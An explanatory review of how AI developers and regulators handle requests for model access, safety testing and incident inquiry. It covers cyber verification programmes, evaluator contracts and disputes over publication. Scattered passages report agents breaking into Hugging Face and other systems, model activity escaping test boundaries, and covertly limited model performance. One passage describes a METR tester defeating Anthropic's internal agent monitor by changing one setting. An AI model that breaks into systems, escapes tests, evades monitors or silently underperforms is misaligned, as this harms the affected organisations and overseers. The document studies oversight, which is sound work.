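# Reviewing How AI Developers and Regulators Decide Requests for Safety Testing, Access and Incident Inquiry

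## Who makes requests, who decides them, and what can be hidden

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, proposed letting roughly 70 more organisations use Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The White House told the company that it opposed the plan. According to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, officials worried about security, and some also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve about 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. An official anonymously confirmed the opposition to Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, and Anthropic declined to comment.

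Companies and governments make many decisions like this one. Developers control their most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models, so anyone who wants to examine one more closely than a paying customer can has to ask. "Request" here means an application to test a model, to obtain access or information, to investigate an incident, or to have a regulator act. The response to a request is a screening decision, and not replying counts as one.

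### Who asks and who answers

Independent researchers probably make most of the requests. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month for its free research credits alone, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), also lists auditors, red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults), workers and unions among those who need access.

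Outside evaluators are organisations that specialise in testing other people's models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, names several. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, METR measures how much substantial work an AI can carry out, and Irregular tests hacking ability. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed in November 2026 to let Apollo, METR and two other firms work inside the company as embedded evaluators.

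Three government bodies come up often. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in 2023, tests models by agreement with their developers, often before release. It assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models under voluntary agreements. In 2025 the government shifted its mandate towards national security, including the search for hidden back doors in adversaries' AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Unlike the other two, it is a regulator, and it has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The Commission had signalled in May that those powers would let it demand access to models such as Mythos, according to the news agency Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026).

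People with an incident to report also make requests. They may be employees, customers or the injured party. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a rival platform, and an organisation in Hugging Face's position has questions only the developer can answer.

The company usually decides requests, because it holds the model. Governments also decide when someone asks a regulator to step in, and they sometimes decide what a company may share. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

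UK AISI did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" but did not explain why. Yet UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The difference may have an ordinary explanation (perhaps the Americans had finished with Astra first), but an outsider can't check it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two refusals by Anthropic within a month. A requester in UK AISI's position deals with a company, but another country's government may make the actual decision.

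### What they ask for and what they get

Requests to test are the most familiar kind, and UK AISI's is typical. Requests for access or information range from a student's application for credits to the Commission's long effort to get access to Mythos. This group also includes Anthropic's April proposal because it concerned other organisations' access, although in that case the company made the request.

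Incident requests concern events that have already happened. In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Euronews first reported the story, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases. Someone who asks a regulator to act, by contrast, can at most obtain an investigation that somebody else runs.

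The answers come in five forms. One is a plain grant, which UK AISI got for GPT-6 Astra. Different developers can answer the same requester very differently. In May 2026 OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no concrete talks on access, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*.

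Requests are often granted with limits. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed access and after long argument over its type and scope. It did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Limits can also apply to what a tester may publish. Companies and evaluators were still negotiating this in October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

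Unlike a refusal, silence may leave a requester unsure where the request stands. Anthropic tells applicants for research credits that if they have heard nothing, the company has not approved them. The rule is clear, and understandable given thousands of forms a month, but an applicant still can't tell whether the company considered and rejected the form or the form was lost.

Withdrawal of access is the harshest outcome for anyone with work under way. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US export-control directive to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no workable way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. The government suspected that a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, could defeat Fable 5's protections against hacking, but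 Anthropic disputed this. Access can also shrink without an announcement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had cut its assessment down to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation.

### How deep the access goes

What a tester can do depends on the type of access. With black-box access, the tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each possible next word, or some of the internal signals (activations) that an input produces. White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

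These definitions follow *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), but the borders between the tiers are not settled. That paper lists fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples) under white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues put it under grey-box access. If a developer promises "grey-box access", it is therefore unclear whether that includes fine-tuning.

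How much access a tester needs depends on the question. NTIA thought that inputs and outputs might be enough to find out whether an application discriminates unlawfully, while a study of what a malicious user could do with a large model might need far more. Testers also need background information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design a new test, let alone rerun one that went wrong.

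Pre-release access means testing a model before the public can use it. If testers wait for the public version, its safety filters can mask what the underlying model can do, and usage caps can keep samples too small for reliable statistics. Their findings also come after the company has decided to release the model.

Developers cite outside test results to persuade governments and the public that a model is safe enough to deploy. When outside testers find nothing dangerous, the strength of that evidence depends largely on how much access they had. A developer knows its own system best, but it is under commercial pressure and can miss things. The more serious testing error is a false negative, in which a model has a dangerous ability that no test finds. Outsiders with different methods and deeper access to the model are more likely to find that ability, and they can also correct tests that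 overstate the danger.

### Who can evaluate independently

Even generous access does not make a tester independent. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, ask that evaluators use their own judgement in choosing methods and interpreting results, and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They also ask that evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests, and that their institution last long enough to keep testing.

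Their framework is called PAAI, for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power has two parts. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tests to run and how to score them. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and model access that the tests need. Access covers the terms and duration of what others provide. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous and fits the place it claims to describe. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose its targets, publish and continue without anyone's approval.

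Sorting evaluators by the two parts of power gives four positions:

| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control it |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the design | Constrained independence: free to act, short of resources | Dependent innovation: good tests, borrowed means |
| Does not control the design | Execution without design: runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: supplies data or labour |

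Adan and colleagues applied this to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only two, a Ugandan speech-recognition study and a South African study of sentiment in tweets, reached high independence. Both controlled their infrastructure as well as their design. No project that controlled only its design got above partial independence. Adan and colleagues concede that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests.

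Their second dataset records the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. The differences between those roles are harder to explain by definitions or poverty. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, and a lead institute ran them on its own platform with its own scoring guides. Canada, a wealthy country, also has no recorded model run in any of the exercises. The documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose those roles or had to accept them.

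Ordinary researchers often rely on free credits, but none of the credit schemes behind the African projects offered long-term access that renews automatically. Adan and colleagues also report that no commercial scheme published its rules on what researchers may publish. They include OpenAI in this finding, which seems doubtful because the application page for its own programme asks applicants to read a sharing and publication policy first.

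### Five things that can stay hidden

Developers have legitimate reasons to refuse requests. A tester who can see a model's word probabilities can sometimes work out its size and architecture, and a dishonest tester with an unfiltered version could use it in a cyberattack. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements and controlled interfaces can probably contain these risks, and NTIA concluded that the risks justify vetting researchers before they see certain components. But outsiders can't tell a sound refusal on security grounds from one meant to keep out an unwelcome critic.

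In a hypothetical case, two university researchers ask a developer for grey-box, pre-release access to test whether its new model behaves better when it can detect that it is being tested. The developer publishes all its criteria: a university post, a safety topic and secure storage for the results. The researchers believe they meet all three. Six weeks later, the developer declines their application in an unsigned email.

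| What can be hidden | What the two researchers know |
|---|---|
| The criteria | All three, from the developer's website |
| How the developer applied them | Nothing. "Secure storage" could mean an encrypted laptop or a guarded data centre |
| The reasons in this case | Nothing. They can't tell which criterion they failed, or on what facts |
| Who decided | Nothing. It could have been a safety researcher, a lawyer or an automatic filter |
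| The overall figures | Nothing. The developer may refuse one applicant in twenty or nineteen |

Even if the developer's criteria are public, the researchers would not know what to change before applying again. They also couldn't confirm that the published list is complete, because nothing they can see would reveal an undisclosed criterion, such as a bias against applicants who have embarrassed the company before.

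Existing programmes disclose different parts of their process. Anthropic publishes the broad topic it funds and the day of the month on which it reviews applications, but it reserves the right to reject applications for any reason and gives no explanations. It mentions how many applications it receives but not how many succeed. OpenAI tells applicants in its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* that it checks relevance, fit with its priorities and whether the applicant is genuine, and that it emails them after the review. It does not promise that the email will include reasons.

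The White House's April refusal is opaque in a different way. Some of the reasons leaked, but no standard did, so the next company can know that officials worried about security but not how much security would have been enough.

The case for secrecy is stronger for some of the five than for others. A developer that published exactly how it detects fake researchers would help them avoid detection. It is much harder to see how publishing a refusal rate could hurt anyone.

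We can ask three things about any screening decision: whether there is a standard, whether outsiders can see if the decider followed it, and whether anyone can change the result. For UK AISI and Mythos 5.1, there is something like a standard, according to an anonymous official, but outsiders can't see how Washington or Anthropic applied it. Because UK AISI tests by agreement, it would have to persuade Washington or Anthropic to get a different result.

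## How AI companies screen individual researchers

Most individual researchers who want special access deal with a web form, an identity check and a help desk. AI companies have built elaborate screening of this kind for computer security, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software could help either the bank or a thief. OpenAI and Anthropic make their public models block much security work, and each runs a verification programme that relaxes those blocks for people it has vetted.

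### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI built its Trusted Access for Cyber programme around GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors looked for suspicious activity, and professionals whose legitimate work triggered them could verify their identity to regain access to the full model. In August 2026 the company reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which it announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

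An individual can apply only for Blue. The applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live somewhere OpenAI offers the programme. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure ways of signing in, and register a physical security key. The key must hold a credential that nobody can copy off it, and two TrustKey models don't qualify. The applicant can start the identity check only after completing these steps.

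OpenAI then reviews the application. It lists "factors such as" identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which leaves room for other factors. It doesn't explain how it weighs these four, or how a researcher without an employer could satisfy the last one. Applicants can check in advance whether their account qualifies, but they can't predict whether OpenAI will approve their application.

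OpenAI designed Blue for defensive work, such as analysing malware or confirming that a patch has fixed a vulnerability. Approved users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models, but Blue approval makes no difference on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. To get fewer refusals from Astra, users need Red, which is for more advanced security testing. Only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access "as an exception", but it doesn't explain how they got it, and nobody can apply for an exception.

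### After a failed check

Several users on OpenAI's forum report getting the same message after a failed application: "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time". An applicant can fix a failed identity check by retaking a blurred passport photo, but won't know what to fix if the account is ineligible under an unstated rule.

The message advises anyone who suspects a mistake to contact Support, but OpenAI's help pages state that Support cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing the document check by Persona, an outside identity firm, and still getting the message. A staff member replied that the programme did not support retries or appeals. As of November 2026, the help pages do allow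 another attempt when the form offers one, but they still mention no appeal.

Keeping the details of the checks from applicants makes sense, since they would also help impostors. But staff could review a doubtful refusal and correct it without revealing those details.

Applicants are left to guess why verification failed. One user in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026) lost access on 7 July because a paid plan had lapsed. The user renewed the plan, as OpenAI had instructed, and submitted the same identity documents as before, but received the failure message. The user later wrote that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts. The published requirements contain no such rule, and the claim may be wrong. Others in the thread blamed a software fault, but none of them could tell whether the cause was a fault or an undisclosed criterion.

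These complaints can't show how often the process goes wrong, since people who got access without trouble have little reason to post. But OpenAI has acknowledged one failure. It says that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, and was at fault. It asked those users to apply again under the current requirements but didn't promise to restore their access.

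Users described the effects in the August 2026 thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One user lost access without an email or warning after using the programme for more than a month. Support confirmed the technical issue and told the user to reapply. The new application failed, and support called this a "definitive eligibility result" that it could not change.

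In its explanation, OpenAI does not specify what the error was. The old process may have admitted people who never qualified, in which case some of the later refusals were correct, or it may have damaged the records of people who did qualify. The refused user needed to know which had happened, but Support could not say. OpenAI now invites affected users who still lack access to reply to the email about reverification.

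OpenAI is more open about its reasons when a user loses access because of their own account settings. If someone removes their security key or lets a plan lapse, the company sends a notice that identifies the unmet requirement. Fixing the account doesn't restore access automatically. The user has to reapply and, after a security lapse, repeat the identity check.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

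Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), dated 6 October, describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a reported weakness is real. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems. Specialized Access covers testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank payment infrastructure. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, but that tier, unlike Blue, includes the company's most capable models.

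An individual applies through an online portal with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, then describes their security work and accepts the programme's terms. Anthropic also requires individuals to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. It will tighten both rules on 15 December 2026.

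No tier of approval permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Researchers may hunt for bugs independently under a public bounty programme, but work for clients needs separate approval. By default, users must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place.

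Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications within two days, and applicants can follow their status in the portal. Red Team applications have a two-week target, which the company says it is currently missing because of demand. Specialized Access has no target, partly because Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government. OpenAI gives individuals no target time.

Anthropic also gives organisations a clearer idea than individuals of what evidence would persuade it. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access, for example, can prepare proof that it has existed for a year, evidence of two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference, although Anthropic warns that meeting the list doesn't guarantee approval. An individual seeking Defense Access gets only general advice, such as linking to sources that Anthropic can check.

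Applicants refused by Anthropic may apply again after seven days. The company recommends reapplying if they have stronger evidence or their circumstances have changed, and suggests checking that they used the right account and verification type. It doesn't promise to tell them which part of the application was weak, so they may have to guess what to improve.

Anthropic used to publish more about refusals. In July 2026, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* still had a section on appeals, with a form. Anthropic wrote there that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The current page no longer includes the form or that statement.

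An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also gave five reasons why an organisation might not get access:

- Its main business might fall outside the programme's defensive purpose.
- Anthropic might be unable to confirm who it was and what it did.
- Its legal environment might create a risk that someone would divert the model's capabilities or compel access to them.
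- It might work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
- It might have applied for a tier with stricter requirements.

The current version omits this list. Anthropic may have dropped some of the reasons, or it may still apply all of them. A police contractor that reads only the current page would not learn that its customers had ever counted against it. If they still do, Anthropic is using a criterion that it no longer publishes.

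### Anthropic's programme for safety researchers

Researchers who want to study Anthropic's models, rather than use them to secure other software, fill in a different form to apply to its External Researcher Access Program. The programme gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits, and occasionally more, for research on AI safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). It covers only the standard models, not unreleased ones or fine-tuning, and excludes researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable.

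Participants also get no exemption from the ordinary usage policy. This matters most to people who study jailbreaks, because they have to send prompts that the policy forbids. If too many of their prompts break the rules, Anthropic can act against their account as it would against any other customer's. The company says it needs this approach to keep a free, high-volume programme sustainable.

Jailbreak researchers can apply to Anthropic's bug bounty, and researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process. The second route probably saves Anthropic a lot of checking, since an employee can vouch for the applicant. It also means that one of the most useful permissions a safety researcher can get depends on knowing someone at the company.

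### What each company discloses

The table compares the programmes for individual applicants on the five things that can stay hidden. It uses OpenAI's help pages as they stood in November 2026, Anthropic's verification page dated 6 October 2026, as it stood on 2 December, and Anthropic's researcher page dated 16 March 2026.

| What can be hidden | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: researcher credits |
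|---|---|---|---|
| The criteria | Detailed account rules; broad factors for the review | Identity and security rules; little on how good the described work must be | AI safety and alignment topics, but Anthropic may reject for any reason |
| How the company applied them | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| The reasons in this case | No details of failed checks; notices do identify a lapsed plan or security setting | An emailed decision, with no promise of reasons | None; applicants infer refusal from silence |
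| Who decided | No person or team identified | No person or team identified | No person or team identified |
| The overall figures | None | None | Number of applications, but not of approvals |

Defense Access offers applicants somewhat more than Blue does, mainly a target date and a clear right to reapply. Several people who complained on OpenAI's forum also wrote that Anthropic had approved them easily. This is weak evidence, because anyone with the opposite experience would have had little reason to join those threads.

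The row on overall figures would be the easiest to improve. Neither company has published an approval rate, a count of reversed decisions or a breakdown by type of applicant for these programmes. These figures could show whether independent researchers do worse than people with an employer.

### Limits without notice

Users can see all these refusals, so they can rephrase the request, report an error or switch to another tool. A company can also accept a request and give a worse answer without telling the user, either by passing the request to a weaker model or by limiting the performance of the model the user chose. Users who don't know about the limit may blame their own question or conclude that the model isn't very good.

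The damage is greater for researchers measuring a model's capabilities, who might record the weakened answer as the best the model can do and publish a result that is too low. Repeating the test wouldn't necessarily help, because the same hidden limit could apply every time.

OpenAI's early safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex came close to this. When the monitors flagged activity as risky, the company sent requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI explained the policy publicly and showed the responding model in its API request logs. But at the time, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice. Other versions were due to follow within days, and until then their users could have received answers from GPT-5.2 without any message on screen.

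OpenAI has since described a more visible process for GPT-5.6, in which it tells users when a request needs an additional safety check and lets them choose whether to retry with a faster, weaker model. It promises that this control will not switch models without telling them. However, after a series of risky-looking requests from an account, OpenAI may check everything that account sends to certain models, including questions unrelated to security or biology. It doesn't publish how many flagged requests trigger these broader checks, and their duration varies.

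Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The model's safeguards openly moved risky cybersecurity and biology requests to another model. But for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Anthropic limited Claude's effectiveness without telling the user. Willison (2026) reproduced the relevant passage from the system card, the safety document released with the model, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

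Anthropic said the capability limits on Claude Fable 5 were meant to avoid speeding up rival developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The company estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back.

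Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the policy almost immediately. The 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a new safeguard that moves flagged requests to an Opus model. The company's apps now show users which model answered. The API blocks flagged requests by default and gives developers a reason and a category. The restriction on frontier development remained. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

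Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard, which Willison also reproduced, deserves some weight. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording their requests until the warning disappears, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests, so Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms after the change. Even so, researchers can work around a false alarm they can see, but a hidden limit can spoil their results.

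In this case Anthropic had published the rule in its system card and concealed only its use in particular conversations. Critics found the rule so quickly because Anthropic had disclosed it. If the company had left it out, users' only evidence would have been some disappointing answers, which every model also gives for ordinary reasons.

### Suspensions and the safe harbour proposal

Companies can also revoke a researcher's existing access, and both offer more of a remedy for this than for a failed verification. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily revoke access to some models when suspicious API activity passes certain thresholds, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If an organisation hasn't given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off all of its users. If it has, OpenAI can cut off just one person, after human review and warnings. Anyone who disputes the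 decision can ask Support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

People whose accounts Anthropic bans can appeal by filling in a form while logged in to the account, and its safeguards team can investigate, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Both companies hear these appeals themselves. Still, a banned user can ask for the decision to be reconsidered, while a person who never passed verification can usually only apply again.

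Researchers had warned about the risk of suspension well before these programmes existed. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which compared the policies of leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They argued that rules against misuse also discouraged honest safety testing, because researchers feared that a company might close their accounts or sue them. They considered company access programmes a poor substitute because the company chose the participants, and its commercial interests could influence the choice.

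The proposed safe harbour has two parts. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and followed the rules for disclosing flaws. They would also protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, with independent review of who qualified. The legal promise alone would do little for a jailbreak researcher on Anthropic's credit programme, whose more immediate worry is losing the account halfway through a study.

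US copyright law forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Petitioners asked for one to protect research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian refused in October 2024 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access, not from the ban on bypassing locks. An exemption would have removed one legal threat to researchers, but companies could still have closed their accounts.

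## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo negotiate a contract with the developer that sets what they may examine, for how long, and what they may publish. A developer can therefore keep something from them without refusing a test, by agreeing to one on terms that leave their question unanswered.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a company's AI agents misbehave while the company's staff are using them. The company instead offers a week of access to the finished model, through an interface much like the one customers use. The evaluator can report how the model behaved in its tests, but it learns nothing about the agents used inside the company, the permissions they had or the monitors meant to catch misbehavior. The company has in effect refused the evaluator's request, yet it can still announce that independent experts tested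 its model.

Frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. New state schemes for licensing evaluators may change this, though California's does not require developers to use a licensed evaluator.

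### The terms of a test

The developer chooses the evaluating organisation and may also vet the individuals it sends. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent from nuclear inspection, where states must consent to individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a company could use the same power to keep out a capable critic.

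Scope means which models, activities and periods the evaluator may examine. Until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also try to sabotage its successor long before either was released.

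In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access. The levels combine the black-box, grey-box and white-box tiers with how much background information the evaluator gets.

| Level | Access to the model | Information, with examples | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal: the model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
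| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial: how the company ran its own tests, how well its filters perform | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive: full internal test reports, the detailed make-up of the training data | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. On their reading, a developer that offers only black-box access and very little information can meet one of the code's standards.

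Some faults can't be seen from outside at any of these levels because they are in the company's systems rather than the model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

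The time outside evaluators get varies as much as the depth of their access. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, is appropriate for most model evaluations. This figure is for testing models, so it is only a rough guide for work inside a company.

| Assessment | Length in calendar days |
|---|---|
| Outside tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 |
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, March 2026 | 21 |
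| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | 22 |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, from December 2026 | 42 |
| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | About 120 |

Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. The number of evaluators also matters. METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks, while Apollo planned to send six to OpenAI for four months, more than thirty times as much labour.

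Evaluators also want to talk to staff, who know which systems are fragile and which tests their colleagues distrust. Employees may tell an evaluator things they haven't raised with management, which is a large part of why these conversations are valuable and also why a company may want to control them.

The last terms govern publication. A developer may have a right of redaction, which lets it remove passages, or a right of consent, which lets it block the whole report. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators had to submit any publication for written approval, and OpenAI checked it for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts also classed the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator who had signed it could not freely explain how it had restricted their work.

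### Why developers want limits

The best argument for tight terms is two accidents during tests of hacking ability. In each, the model's activity spread beyond the boundaries the testers had set. Two outside partners, one of them UK AISI, identified the accidents, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed them on 4 August. OpenAI attributed them to the testers' configurations and controls combined with the models' growing abilities, and tightened its approach to outside testing.

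Some of these tests use lowered safeguards, which make an escape more dangerous. A developer therefore has good reason to control who may start the test, where it runs and which networks the model can reach. This danger doesn't justify letting the developer decide which findings the tester may publish.

Keeping the work in-house does not remove the danger either. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own testing, and Anthropic has disclosed three incidents in which models in misconfigured tests got into other organisations' systems. Still, a developer can supervise visitors on its premises and keep sensitive material on its own machines, so it can show them more than it could safely send over the internet. This is the main reason Charnock and colleagues favour embedded evaluation.

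They also take seriously the risk that an evaluator who has worked inside one company could carry its methods to a rival, even unintentionally. US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at an institution they supervised, and AI companies could require a similar wait before an evaluator joins a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might pose less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival at once.

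Legal exposure is harder to manage. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, so a frank evaluation could become evidence against the company that invited it. This is a current concern for OpenAI, which California sued in November over the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would give no assurance.

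### The promises of September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. He said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence".

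"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since a company's employees don't all have the same access. Charnock and colleagues suggest comparing the evaluator with a senior alignment researcher, or with an employee who does similar risk assessments. They also suggest that the developer grant the evaluator's further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator that reason. This would amount to a duty to give a statement of reasons to the evaluator, but not to the public.

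In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Trump called it "morally binding", but it did not specify how the evaluations should work, according to Reuters.

That month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter: independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too few resources or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions about their models.

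### The dispute over publication

By early October the companies and the evaluators were arguing about who would control the reports. As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control, two anonymous sources told Reuters. The companies worried about exposing their trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

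By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, one person said. Anthropic told Reuters that it was not accurate to say it wanted significant control in all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it said, it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it.

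Anthropic's right to approve new firms' reports makes some sense, because a newcomer is more likely to misread an unfamiliar system or accidentally reveal a secret. But a right to comment would deal with most misreadings. A right to approve goes further, and it applies to the firms in the weakest position to object. Anthropic also decides when a firm stops being new, so a firm that wants to lose that status has a reason to keep its early reports mild, even if Anthropic never asks it to.

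Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, it can withhold approval from Faculty's reports, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control.

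OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is a clear change from the contracts it had published a year earlier.

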